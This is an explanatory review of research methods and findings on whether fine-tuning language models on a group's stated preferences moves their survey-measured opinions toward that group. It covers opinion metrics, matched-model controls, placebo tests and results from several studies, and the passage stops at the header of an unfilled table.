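# Does training a language model on a group's stated preferences move its opinions toward that group?

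## What is being tested, and what comparison would test it?

A large language model is a program that, given some text, assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Developers train the models behind chatbots in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model to better predict an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, they adjust it further with a much smaller and more deliberately chosen set of examples. A chatbot's tone and refusals come largely from post-training, as do some of the positions it takes on contested subjects.

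Researchers, and at least one large developer, have used the stated preferences of a particular group in that second stage. Stated preferences are what people say they believe or want, whether by answering a survey, rating a chatbot's replies or writing principles for it to follow. The researchers and developers hope the finished model's answers will come closer to the group's own.

Suppose a developer collects input from two thousand residents of a town, trains a model on it and announces that the model now reflects the community. Comparing the model's answers to opinion questions before and after training isn't enough to show that the announcement is true. The answers will very often have moved toward the residents' answers, but they might have moved just as far if the developer had used input from a different town.

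### What a model's "opinion" is

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues set out the usual way to measure a model's opinions in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They gave nine models multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, a US survey organisation, with the options lettered. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave to each letter as its next output, excluded the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to one. A model that puts 0.6 on "a great deal", 0.3 on "some" and 0.1 on "none" has an opinion distribution of 60, 30 and 10 per cent on that question. A group's opinion distribution is the share of its respondents who chose each option. The option with the largest share is the group's majority answer, even if fewer than half chose it.

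The experiments need only the model's outputs, such as its ratings, and do not require it to believe anything. Santurkar and colleagues say in a footnote that they do not regard models as having opinions of their own. In Terry (2026), *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, the chatbot model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was asked to rate its support for gay marriage from 0 to 9. It answered 9 with near certainty, yet its explanations of such ratings tended to open with a denial that an AI has personal opinions.

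Models also start out closer to some groups' opinions than to others'. On Santurkar and colleagues' 0-to-1 similarity scale, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with people who describe themselves as very conservative, before anyone had trained it on either group's survey answers. So a model that is close to a community's opinions after training may have been just as close before it.

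### What further training changes

Pretraining sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers its behaviour depends on. Further training adjusts some or all of them to make certain outputs more probable, but much of what the model learned in pretraining survives. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), using cognitive biases such as the framing effect rather than political opinions. They trained each of two pretrained models separately on two instruction datasets. Models that shared a pretrained starting point had more similar biases than models that shared only the later training data. A comparison between models trained on different groups should therefore start from the same pretrained model.

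Three training methods come up again and again in this literature, together with one technique that involves no training.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model a question with a target answer and raises the probability of that answer. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write the loss that training minimises as −log π(y\*|x), averaged over the training questions, where π(y\*|x) is the probability that the model gives to the target answer y\* on question x. The loss is lowest when this probability is one. If the target is always the group's majority answer, then with enough training the model gives only that answer, even if just 55 per cent of the group chose it.

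Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one chosen and one rejected. It makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, and uses a frozen copy of the starting model to discourage large departures from it. DPO is a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers first use human comparisons to train a reward model that scores replies, then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly.

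Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model produce several answers to the same question, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The "group" in the name is the batch of answers, not a group of people. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* that the method provides little training signal when most of the sampled answers are the same.

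A persona prompt is an instruction, placed before the question, to answer as a member of a named group. It does not change the model's weights, so the model is the same as before once the prompt is removed. Santurkar and colleagues tried persona prompts in three forms, as a direct request to pretend to be a member of the group, as a short biography, and as the answer to an earlier survey question.

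### Survey answers, ratings and principles

The three kinds of stated preference probably differ in how much they tell a model about what a group thinks.

A survey respondent who ticks "legal in most cases" on a question about abortion is directly stating the opinion that the later test measures, in the same multiple-choice form. If training on any kind of input from a group moves a model toward that group, training on survey answers should.

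A rating of a chatbot's reply is a less direct measure of a person's opinions than a survey answer. Developers can collect such ratings by group. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) recruited 23,404 people in Britain and the United States to evaluate 28 models, and sorted the participants by age, ethnicity, location and politics. But a person may prefer one reply to another because it is shorter, clearer or better informed. Two people who disagree about immigration can both prefer the better-written answer about it, and many conversations never touch a disputed subject. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes training data built from a group's survey answers as more concentrated and more opinionated than general feedback data.

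Written principles are even further removed. In Collective Constitutional AI, for example, Anthropic trained a model on principles that members of the US public had proposed and voted on. A principle such as "be fair to everyone" has to be interpreted, usually by another model, before it affects any answer, and people on both sides of a dispute can agree with it. Voting may make this worse, because the principles that win broad support are likely to be those that least distinguish one public from another.

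A positive result from training on survey answers therefore doesn't show that training on ratings or principles would work, and a null result from training on principles doesn't show that training on survey answers fails.

### Why before-and-after is not enough

Measuring the model before training shows how much it already agreed with the town. If it matched the town on 30 per cent of questions before training and 45 per cent after, its initial opinions can't account for all of the later agreement. But the earlier measurement doesn't show whether the town's stated preferences caused the 15-point increase.

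Comparing a trained model only with the original can be misleading, as Terry's experiment shows. Terry trained one copy of a model to name sports teams from the coastal United States as its favourites and another to name teams from the South, using just under a hundred examples each, and predicted that the coastal copy would move left and the southern copy right. Both copies differed substantially from the original on several political questions, but on most questions they gave similar answers to each other. Both supported the Second Amendment more than the original had, and both often rated their support for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, at 0, where the original gave 5. A researcher who had trained only the coastal copy and compared it with the original could have concluded that a preference for coastal teams lowers a model's support for ICE. Terry suggests that both copies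 may simply have learned to state opinions, which the original usually disclaimed, and allows that some of the movement may be incoherence. With only nine questions and one training run for each set of teams, the experiment provides little evidence about how sports preferences affect political opinions.

Training on surveys produces some gains that are not specific to the group whose answers are used. Liu and colleagues begin every training sequence with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because it teaches the model to put an option number where the answer belongs, and a model that has just learned this may well match every group better than before. Training can also move a model toward popular answers. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), fine-tuning on the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, raised the accuracy of models' predictions by 8.2 to 14.6 points, but it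 also reduced the spread of their answers and moved them toward the most common answer. When two groups share a most common answer, this shift brings a model closer to both.

### The matched model

The test needs a second model, trained in the same way on another group's answers. It must share the first model's pretrained starting point, training questions, number of examples and settings, so that only the answers differ. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (2026) uses a strict version of this rule. Its control models have the same prompts, answer vocabulary, number and order of examples, and training budget as the main model, and differ only in which answer goes with which prompt.

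Write s(T, G) for the share of test questions on which the model trained on group T gives the majority answer of group G. The own-group advantage for group A is then

s(A, A) − s(B, A).

Both terms compare the model with group A's answers, but they differ in whose input the model trained on. The difference s(A, A) − s(A, B) would be the wrong comparison because it measures whether the model trained on A is nearer to A than to B. If the untrained model already leaned toward A, this difference would be positive even if the training had done nothing.

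The test questions should be ones on which the two groups disagree. If A and B have the same majority answer, a model that gives it gets credit for matching both groups, so such questions can only dilute the result. An advantage of 20 points on 100 disputed questions shrinks to 2 points if the researcher averages in 900 more on which the groups agree and the two models do equally well. Liu and colleagues kept only the Pew questions on which their two groups' majority answers differed, which left 200 for political party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. This filter is coarse, because it also keeps questions on which the groups barely differ, such as one that splits one group 51 to 49 and the other 49 to 51.

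In an invented example, two groups, A and B, disagree on 100 questions. A researcher trains one copy of a model on A's stated preferences and another on B's, then counts how often each copy gives A's majority answer and how often it gives B's.

| Model (invented figures) | Matches A | Matches B | Matches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Trained on A | 45 | 42 | 13 |
| Trained on B | 43 | 44 | 13 |

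Training on A raised the model's matches with A from 30 to 45, but training another copy on B raised its matches with A from 30 to 43. So 13 of the 15 points gained came from training on survey answers of some sort, and 2 came from the answers being A's. Without the second copy, a developer could have credited all 15 points to A's answers. The same comparison for B also gives a 2-point difference, 44 against 42.

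The last column shows where the other 13 points came from. The untrained model gave an answer that neither group favoured on 40 of the 100 questions, and after either kind of training it did so on only 13. Mostly it had learned to stop choosing options that few people choose. That is a real improvement for a developer who wants a model that resembles A, but it isn't evidence that A's input mattered much, because training on B's input would have produced nearly all of it. If the copy trained on B had stayed at 30 matches with A, all 15 points would have come from A's input.

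### Could the remaining 2 points be something else?

If the 100 questions, or close paraphrases of them, were also in the training data, the model trained on A may be repeating A's answers without having learned anything about A's outlook. Held-out questions, which are used only for testing, remove that possibility. It matters a good deal how much they differ from the training questions. Zhao and colleagues held out a fifth of the questions in each survey. Dierking and colleagues, who trained models toward one side or the other of cultural disagreements such as individualism against collectivism, held out every question about work and family, plus a third of the questions on each remaining topic. To match a side's answers on work and family, their models had to apply a leaning learned from other subjects.

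Liu and colleagues partly defend testing a model on questions whose meaning its training covered. A developer may well try to cover every opinion question it can foresee, and it then needs to know whether the model gives the intended answer when a user words the question differently. So they trained on 25 rewordings of each training question, and reported results separately for questions whose meaning the training had covered and for questions it had not. That seems right, as long as nobody treats the results on covered questions as proof that the model has adopted the group's views in general.

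The 2 points could also be luck, for instance in the choice of questions. Suppose that on 10 of the 100 questions only the copy trained on A gives A's answer, and on 8 others only the copy trained on B does. That would fit the 45 and 43 in the table, and 18 coin tosses split at least that unevenly about four times in five.

Training itself also adds noise. Every run depends on a random seed, a number that sets, among other things, the order of the training examples, and changing the seed yields a somewhat different model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained one configuration three times to reason in Greek, changing only the seed, and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been trying to explain, and the variation between runs was about twice the sampling error implied by a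 benchmark of that size. They calculate that a comparison needs roughly 2 × (3.24 σ/Δ)² runs of each model, where σ is the standard deviation between runs (4.4 points in their case) and Δ is the difference to detect. With that much noise, detecting a 2-point difference would take about 100 runs of each model.

Opinion scores may vary less across seeds than scores on Greek logic puzzles. Itzhak and colleagues found that changing the seed had only a small effect on their models' cognitive biases. But in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), scores on one standard language test had a variance of 18 across five seeds, or a standard deviation of just over 4 points. The only way to know how much the seed matters in a given experiment is to run several seeds and report the spread. A small own-group advantage from a single run of each model is nearly impossible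 to interpret.

### The placebo group

Even if the advantage survives all this, it would help to know how large an advantage the procedure produces when there is no group to find. The researcher can build a placebo by pooling the respondents from A and B, dividing them at random into two sets, and repeating every step from the majority answers to the held-out test. The two sets differ only by chance, so repeating the split many times gives a range of advantages that arise without a real group difference. The advantage found with the real groups should lie outside that range.

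However, random halves of a large sample will agree on almost every question, so the two placebo models may differ little simply because they train on nearly the same data. A more demanding placebo keeps the disputed questions and uses a coin toss on each one to decide which of two imaginary groups gets A's answer and which gets B's. The imaginary groups then disagree as often as the real ones do, but without a consistent outlook behind their answers, so a model can memorise the answers but can't extend them to new questions except by chance.

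Researchers have used placebos like this on related problems, with mixed results for the real data. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) examines training on human preferences between replies. In each setting, the researchers retrained the model ten times, each time randomly reassigning which replies to a prompt counted as preferred. The real preferences improved how well the model separated preferred replies from the rest more than any of the forty reassignments did. If the preferences had carried no information, the real data would have ranked first among the eleven versions in any one setting about one time in eleven.

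Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, got the opposite result. They built a model to predict how 5,002 people had rated online comments for toxicity, and added components for each rater's gender, age, education or sexual orientation. Then they shuffled the raters among the groups. The shuffled version did as well as the real one. For women, the average score was 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with shuffled ones, and the difference was not statistically significant for any group. The language model was small by present standards, and it already had each person's own ratings to learn from, so a group label had less to add. Without the shuffled version, the occasional small gains over the plain model might have been mistaken for an effect of demography. *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) gives a similar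 hint, since drawing the training sample equally from each ethnic group did not consistently bring the model closer to minority respondents than drawing it at random.

Zhao and colleagues used the own-against-other comparison on held-out questions in an experiment with 13 US demographic groups, but they trained each model only once and did not run a placebo. They suggest a random partition of respondents as a next step, partly because groups differ in how united they are and in how far their answers lie from the model's starting point. Either difference could make one group easier to learn than another, whatever its members believe.

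## How is the gap between a model's answers and a group's answers measured?

One way to measure how close a model is to a group is to count how often it gives the group's majority answer, as in the invented table above. Other measures compare the whole distributions of opinion, and the same training run can bring a model closer to the group by the first measure and move it further away by these. Many researchers take the groups' survey answers from two collections published in 2023.

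### Two collections of survey questions

Santurkar and colleagues built the first, OpinionQA, from 15 polls that Pew ran between 2017 and 2021 on its American Trends Panel, a pool of respondents from across the United States. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, privacy, gender and trust in science. Each poll had about 2,500 to 10,000 respondents. For every question, the researchers calculated how answers were distributed among all respondents and within each of 60 groups, using Pew's weights to correct for people the sample over- or under-represents. The groups are defined by twelve attributes, including party, ideology, religion, income, education, age and race.

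OpinionQA also keeps each person's answers together with their demographic details, so other researchers can define the groups differently. Zhao and colleagues, who count 1,506 questions in the same polls, made two political groups by placing independents with the party they lean toward and dropping people who lean toward neither.

Polls can include too few members of a small group to measure its opinions reliably. A group that makes up 1 per cent of a poll of 2,500 has 25 members in the sample, and Zhao and colleagues use a question for a group only if more than 30 members answered it. Even with 31 respondents, a share near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 9 points, so a majority answer that leads by a few points could easily be due to sampling error.

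The second collection, GlobalOpinionQA, covers many countries. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, built it from 2,203 questions in Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 in the World Values Survey. The researchers worked at Anthropic and tested one of the company's models. The collection groups respondents only by country, so it has the share of Nigerians who chose each option, for example, but no separate figures for young Nigerians or Nigerian Christians.

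Most of the questions were asked in only a few countries. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, wanted to compare the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia, and found just 245 questions with answers from all seven.

A researcher can therefore use OpinionQA to distinguish Democrats' answers from Republicans', and GlobalOpinionQA to distinguish Americans' answers from Jordanians'. Neither dataset would settle the previous section's claim about the town, so the developer would have to ask the town's residents the test questions.

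### Reading a distribution from a model

Santurkar and colleagues read a model's opinion distribution from the probabilities it gives to the option letters. Each letter is a token, the unit (a word or a piece of one) in which a model produces text, and the researchers look up the logarithm of the probability that it comes right after "Answer:". In their example, a question about how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence, the values are −0.6 for A ("a great deal"), −0.8 for B ("a fair amount"), −13.4 for C and −14.8 for D. Raising *e* to these powers gives 0.549, 0.449 and two numbers near zero. Dividing each by their sum gives an opinion distribution of 55 per cent for A, 45 per cent for B and almost nothing for C and D.

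OpenAI and AI21 Labs, the companies that ran the models, returned only the 100 and 10 most likely tokens, respectively. When an answer's letter was not among them, the researchers gave it the highest probability it could have had.

Durmus and colleagues start the model's reply with a phrase like "If I had to choose, my answer would be", followed by an opening bracket. They then read the probability of each letter as the next token. This leaves the model little room to decline.

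Zhao and colleagues score written replies instead of answer letters. They had another model rewrite each survey question as something a chatbot user might ask, and write replies that argue for each option. An option's score is the average log probability per token that the tested model gives to the replies for it. They average per token because long replies would otherwise score lower just for being long.

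Reading a model's opinions from the letters or numbers it picks works only if the model has learned to answer with them. Liu and colleagues put their questions to three base models, which had been pretrained but not post-trained, and all three chose the first option on at least 94.9 per cent of the questions in every set. The researchers decided that these answers could not count as preferences and left them out of the analysis. Santurkar and colleagues, who had used older base models, checked for this kind of problem by shuffling the options, which lowered all the scores a little but left the ranking of models and groups much the same. Still, a base model's "before" score may depend largely on the order in which Pew listed the options, which is one more reason not to rely on before-and-after comparisons.

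### Comparing two distributions

Many survey questions have ordered options, from "a great deal" down to "not at all". If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to the group than one that always answers "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues wanted a measure that reflects this, and chose the Wasserstein distance. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where moving a share of the answers by one option costs that share, moving it by two options costs twice as much, and so on. If F₁(k) and F₂(k) are the shares of the two distributions that fall on the first k of N options, the distance is

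WD = |F₁(1) − F₂(1)| + |F₁(2) − F₂(2)| + … + |F₁(N − 1) − F₂(N − 1)|.

Its largest possible value is N − 1, when one distribution lies wholly on the first option and the other wholly on the last. The OpinionQA alignment score turns this into a similarity between 0 and 1 and averages it over the set of questions Q:

alignment = (1/|Q|) × Σ [1 − WD/(N − 1)].

A score of 1 means the two distributions are identical on every question. Some questions list a hedge such as "neither good nor bad" as the last option, although it doesn't belong at the end of the scale. Santurkar and colleagues place it at the average position of the other options, so "very good", "very bad" and "neither" get positions 1, 2 and 1.5.

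Durmus and colleagues use one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, again averaged over questions. For a model's distribution P and a country's distribution C, let M be the average of the two. Then

similarity = 1 − √(½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(C‖M)),

where KL(P‖M), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the sum over the options of P × log(P/M). It is zero when P and M are the same and grows as they separate. The order of the options plays no part in this. In the example above, where everyone in the group answers "a great deal", a model that always says "a fair amount" gets the same score as one that always says "not at all". With four options, their Wasserstein-based scores would be 0.667 and 0.

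Published Jensen-Shannon scores are hard to compare because they depend on the base of the logarithm and on whether the formula includes a square root. Durmus and colleagues do not give the base where they define the score. With base 2 the score runs from 0 to 1, but with natural logarithms it cannot fall below 0.17. The square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence is the Jensen-Shannon distance. Ryan and colleagues say that they follow Durmus and colleagues, but they write "divergence".

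### Counting matches

Mode match compares only the top answer in each distribution. It is the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is the group's majority answer, written s(T, G) in the previous section.

Checking only whether the model's top answer matches the group's majority answer ignores how probable the top answer is. A model that raises its probability of giving the majority answer from 49 to 51 per cent can start to match the group, while one that raises it from 5 to 45 per cent may still not match.

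Liu and colleagues compare two groups at once with an agreement score. If n₁ is the number of questions on which the model gives the first group's majority answer, and n₂ the number on which it gives the second group's, then

agreement score = n₁/(n₁ + n₂).

A score of 0.5 means the model matches both groups equally often. In the previous section's invented table, the untrained model matched A and B on 30 questions each, so it scores 0.50. The copy trained on A scores 45/87, or 0.52, and the copy trained on B scores 43/87, or 0.49.

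The formula leaves out questions on which the model gives neither group's answer, so a model that matches A on nine questions, B on one and neither on ninety would score 0.9. Liu and colleagues measured how often their models gave neither answer. On questions whose meaning the training had covered, the average was 2.5 per cent or less in every case but one, where it was 8.5 per cent. On questions the training had not covered, the averages ranged from 7.7 to 18.9 per cent. The researchers also calculated the scores by dividing n₁ by the total number of questions. This generally lowered the scores on questions the training had not covered, but did not change their conclusions.

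### One question, opposite results

Suppose a question has three ordered options, "a lot", "some" and "none", and a group's answers split 55, 25 and 20 per cent. Before training, a model's distribution is 38, 40 and 22. After training on the group's majority answers, it is 100, 0 and 0.

Before training, the model's top answer is "some", which doesn't match the group's most common answer, "a lot". After training, the model's top answer is also "a lot", so mode match on this question goes from 0 to 1.

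The score based on Wasserstein distance changes in the opposite direction. Turning 38/40/22 into the group's distribution requires moving 15 points one step, from "some" to "a lot", and 2 points two steps, from "none" to "a lot". The distance is 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19, so the score is 1 − 0.19/2 = 0.905. Turning 100/0/0 into the group's distribution requires moving 25 points one step and 20 points two steps. The distance is 0.65, so the score falls to 1 − 0.65/2 = 0.675. The Jensen-Shannon score also falls.

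| Model's answers, in per cent | Mode match | Wasserstein-based score | Jensen-Shannon score (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38/40/22 (before training) | miss | 0.905 | 0.844 |
| 100/0/0 (after training) | hit | 0.675 | 0.478 |
| An even three-way split | tie | 0.825 | 0.811 |

The Jensen-Shannon scores before and after training would be 0.870 and 0.565 with natural logarithms, or 0.976 and 0.727 with base 2 but no square root. The score falls in all these versions, but by very different amounts.

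The last row shows that an alignment score of 0.8 can mean very little. A model that spreads its answers evenly, and so has no leaning, gets 0.825 on the Wasserstein-based measure, well above the score of the model that always gives the group's most popular answer. A fall in the score after training therefore doesn't show that the model failed to learn what the group thinks.

### Which measure suits which aim

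Which result to believe depends on what the model is for. Zhao and colleagues use mode match because they are thinking of a chatbot that takes one position per conversation, and they make no claim to reproduce the spread of opinion within a group. That is a fair reason, but if the chatbot gives the majority answer in every conversation, it will never express the views of the 45 per cent of the group who chose something else, even though it is supposed to represent them too.

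The untrained model in the example is better for predicting a poll, because the trained one would predict unanimity in a divided group. A measure of the whole distribution is therefore better for that purpose. The Wasserstein-based score suits ordered scales, while the Jensen-Shannon score makes more sense for options with no natural order, such as when respondents pick the most important problem from a list of national problems.

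The agreement score is convenient for testing whether one group's input matters more than another's, but like mode match, it has to be compared between the two matched models.

The own-group advantage can be calculated with any of these measures, and it can be large even when training has moved a model away from its group. Suppose a second group, B, splits 20/25/55 on the same question, and training on B's majority answers produces a model that always says "none". That model has a Wasserstein-based score of 0.325 against A's distribution, while the model trained on A scores 0.675, so the own-group advantage for A is 0.35. But the untrained model scored 0.905, closer to A than either trained model. The choice of group affected the result, but training on A still made the model match A's overall distribution less well. A researcher has to report both the advantage and the change from before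 to after training to show both effects.

### What happens to refusals

Pew's respondents can decline to answer, and OpinionQA includes "Refused" as an option. Because "Refused" has no place on a scale from "a lot" to "none", Santurkar and colleagues drop it before rescaling and report refusals separately. People declined about 1.5 per cent of the time. The three text-davinci models put 1.8 to 3.8 per cent of their probability on refusing, and the other six models put between 13 and 21 per cent on it. The researchers describe the models' refusal rates as low, which is accurate only for the text-davinci models.

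Excluding refusals can change a score a lot. In the example, a model might put 80 per cent on "Refused" and 11, 5 and 4 per cent on the three answers. After rescaling, its distribution is 55/25/20, which matches the group's exactly and scores 1 on either distance measure, even though the model would decline four times out of five. If "Refused" were kept as a fourth option and nobody in the group had chosen it, the Jensen-Shannon score would be 0.219 and the model's most likely answer would no longer match the group's.

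Rescaling also magnifies small differences. In this model, a one-percentage-point change in the raw probability of "a lot" becomes a change of about five points after rescaling. The scores of a model that mostly refuses therefore depend on small probabilities that may be largely noise.

Durmus and colleagues do not describe a separate rule for refusals. Some of the questions they print list "Don't know" or "DK/Refused" as options, and their formula includes every listed option. A model that often declines to answer, or a country where many people declined, could therefore score differently than under OpinionQA's rule.

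How refusals are scored matters in training experiments because a model can learn to refuse less often. If a model learns to answer more often but keeps the same relative preferences, its score stays the same when refusals are excluded and rises for every group when they are counted as misses. Comparing it with a matched model trained on another group's answers guards against this false gain if both models learn to answer equally often, so researchers should report the refusal rate for each.

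### Where models stood in 2023, and a later reading

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models in 2023 and found that all 60 groups were closer to the US public as a whole than any of the models was. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

The base models were closest to people who were moderate, on lower incomes, and Protestant or Roman Catholic. The OpenAI models tuned on human feedback or demonstrations were closer to people who were liberal, well educated and on high incomes. AI21's tuned model, however, behaved much like the base models.

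The pattern in the worked example also appears in real data. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.772 with very conservative people and 0.774 with liberals, so it hardly leaned at all. text-davinci-003 scored 0.661 and 0.721 with the same groups, so it leaned toward liberals but was further from them than davinci was. This is probably because it typically put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one option. When the researchers compared it with sharpened versions of each group's distribution, in which nearly all the weight falls on the majority answer, it came close to liberals and moderates. The smallest of the nine models, ada, had the highest score with all five ideological groups, as a model might if its answers were spread fairly evenly.

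Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models resembled the people OpenAI had reported hiring to give feedback, many of whom were young and had college degrees. The resemblance is suggestive, but they warn against concluding that their method had recovered the raters' opinions, because OpenAI had not published the data behind its commercial models. There was also no matched model trained on feedback from other people.

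Evidence is mixed on whether training moves a model toward the opinions of particular countries. Anthropic's model gave answers closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Most of the feedback used to train it came from North Americans, but when Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of that training, they found, to their surprise, no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. Ryan and colleagues compared open models before and after each stage of post-training, and found that post-training moved the models toward US opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria, but not relative to Brazil, Germany or Australia. For three of their four final models, the preference judgments came from OpenAI's GPT-4 rather than from people, so the shift is poor evidence that human raters passed on their own opinions.

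*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) applied the OpinionQA formula to 144 World Values Survey questions and 66 countries and regions. GPT-5 had the highest average score of the models tested, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1, from a Chinese developer, scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.786 with Egypt, and was not especially close to China. These scores can't be compared with those from 2023, even though the formula is the same, because the researchers showed each model five examples and asked it to write a percentage for every option instead of using token probabilities. They regard token probabilities as poorly calibrated, and some models do not provide them. A model can do well at this task by predicting how people tend to answer, whatever it would answer itself.

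## Does training on a group's survey answers move a model toward that group?

Training on a group's survey answers moves a model toward that group. On questions that divide two groups, training on one group's answers usually moves the model further toward that group than training on the other's would. The most thorough evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who trained matched models on the answers of 13 groups of Americans. The effect was large for Democrats and Republicans and modest on average. For a few groups, it was too small to distinguish from chance.

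### Turning a poll into conversations

Zhao and colleagues trained on the same kind of rewritten material they used for scoring. They used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to turn each OpinionQA question into a user's message and a set of replies for each option. The message raises the topic without giving an opinion or mentioning the options. A question about gun access might become "I keep going back and forth on gun laws, how much difference do you think they make?" (an invented example). The replies are two to five sentences long, and an automated check removed any that refused or hedged. The researchers dropped any question that had no replies left for one of the options, which left 1,330 of the original 1,506.

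They trained the models on 1,065 of these questions and held out 265. The held-out questions come from the same polls, so most of them cover subjects that were also in the training questions. For example, a model tested on a held-out question about guns has usually been trained on other questions about guns from the same poll.

For each group and each training question, the researchers assembled 30 pairs of replies. In each pair, the chosen reply argued for the group's majority answer and the rejected reply argued for another option. The 13 groups came from five divisions of the population: two groups by party, two by gender, and three each by education, income and marital status. Within a division, every model trained on the same questions and the same number of pairs, so the models' training differed mainly in the groups' answers.

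The training data for each division included only questions on which at least two groups had different majority answers. Democrats and Republicans differed on 939 of the 1,065 training questions, and men and women differed on 450. Those counts are surprisingly high. Liu and colleagues kept only 200 questions on party from the same collection. The two teams may have started with different numbers of questions or calculated majority answers differently.

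Zhao and colleagues started from four open chat models: Qwen2.5 in two sizes, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3. All are small by current standards, with fewer than 10 billion weights. They trained each model with SFT, using only the chosen replies, and separately with DPO, using the full pairs. In both cases, they trained a small set of added weights and kept the original ones frozen.

The third method was a persona prompt that told the model to keep in mind that the user had a certain persona, such as "Education level: HS or less". This is unusual for a persona prompt, because it describes the user instead of telling the model to answer as a member of the group. If it has little effect, the models don't adjust their opinions much to suit a described user, but they might still match Democrats' opinions if told to answer as a Democrat.

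### Own group against other group

Zhao and colleagues counted how often each model preferred a given group's answer on held-out questions where two groups' majority answers differ. The table compares models trained on that group with models trained on another group from the same division. The figures are averages over the four starting models and the five divisions.

| Method | Trained on the group | Trained on another group | Own-group advantage | Significant comparisons |
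|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 29.1% | 29.1% | 0 points | 0 of 20 |
| Persona prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% | 2.1 points | 4 of 20 |
| SFT | 37.7% | 30.3% | 7.4 points | 12 of 20 |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% | 12.7 points | 16 of 20 |

In the persona prompt's row, "trained on" means the prompt named the group. Two of the advantages differ by 0.1 from those calculated from the percentages, presumably because of rounding.

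The column for models trained on another group shows what before-and-after measurements would miss. In the invented table in the first section, most of the gain came from training on survey answers of any kind. Under DPO, training on another group's answers lowered the matches slightly, from 29.1 to 28.0 per cent. The 11.5-point rise in the models trained on the group itself therefore can't be something that any survey data would have produced. Under SFT, 1.2 points of the 8.6-point rise also appeared in models trained on another group. (Zhao and colleagues write that this rate stayed at or below its starting level under SFT too, but their own table has it rising.)

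The fall under DPO can hide a general improvement. On a question that divides two groups, a model that adopts B's answer can't also give A's, so successful training on B reduces the matches with A. Since the averages cover every pair of groups in both directions, they also show how often the models preferred an answer that neither group favoured, which fell from 41.8 per cent of the time before training to 31.4 per cent after DPO. The models abandoned unpopular options, as in the invented table, but replaced them with the answers of the group they had trained on. The size of the own-group advantage is better evidence of this than the 1.1-point fall.

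DPO may have produced the larger advantage because it trains on pairs of replies that differ mainly in which side they take. Both replies in a pair are short, blunt and written by the same model. SFT trains only on the chosen reply, so it raises the probability of that reply's style along with its opinion.

The significance counts come from McNemar's test, which uses only the questions on which exactly one of two models gives the group's answer and checks whether the split is too uneven to be chance. There are 20 comparisons, one for each starting model in each division, with about 171 questions in each. If the choice of group made no difference, about one of the 20 would be significant. The comparisons aren't independent, because all four models answered the same questions, but 16 were significant, far more than chance would explain.

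The own-group advantage varied widely between divisions. With DPO, it was 26.8 points for party and 7.2 for marital status. Among individual groups, it ranged from 28.9 points for Democrats and 24.6 for Republicans to about 4 for middle-income people and previously married people, and the last two results were not statistically significant. Some of the difference between divisions may come from the amount of training, since each party's model was trained on 28,170 pairs and each marital-status model on 19,350. Zhao and colleagues compare groups only within a division for this reason.

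Dierking and colleagues found a much bigger effect in a smaller experiment with groups that disagree more. They used SFT to train one model on the majority answers of very liberal Democrats and another on those of very conservative Republicans, using questions from Pew polls since 2019. They reduced each question to two opposing answers and kept it only if more than 65 per cent of one group chose one answer and more than 65 per cent of the other group chose the other. On 374 held-out questions, the models gave their own group's answer 93 per cent of the time on average and the other group's answer the remaining 7 per cent, an own-group advantage of 86 points.

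The untrained model had given the liberal answer on 82 per cent of these questions, so the copy trained on conservatives had to reverse most of its answers. It must have given the conservative answer at least 86 per cent of the time for the average to reach 93. Conditions favoured a large effect, though, because the groups were extreme, they clearly disagreed on every question, and the test used the same two-option format as the training. Zhao and colleagues' models had to prefer one written argument over several others, on questions where the groups might barely differ. How far training moves a model's answers seems to depend heavily on the choice of groups and questions, and on how closely the test resembles the training. Liu and colleagues, who trained on mixtures of two groups' answers, likewise found that the shift extended to questions outside the training data but was smaller there.

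### Some groups gained more than others

Every group's mode match rose under DPO on the full set of held-out questions, including those on which groups agree. The increases varied widely between groups, as these averages over the four starting models show.

| Group | Mode match before | After DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
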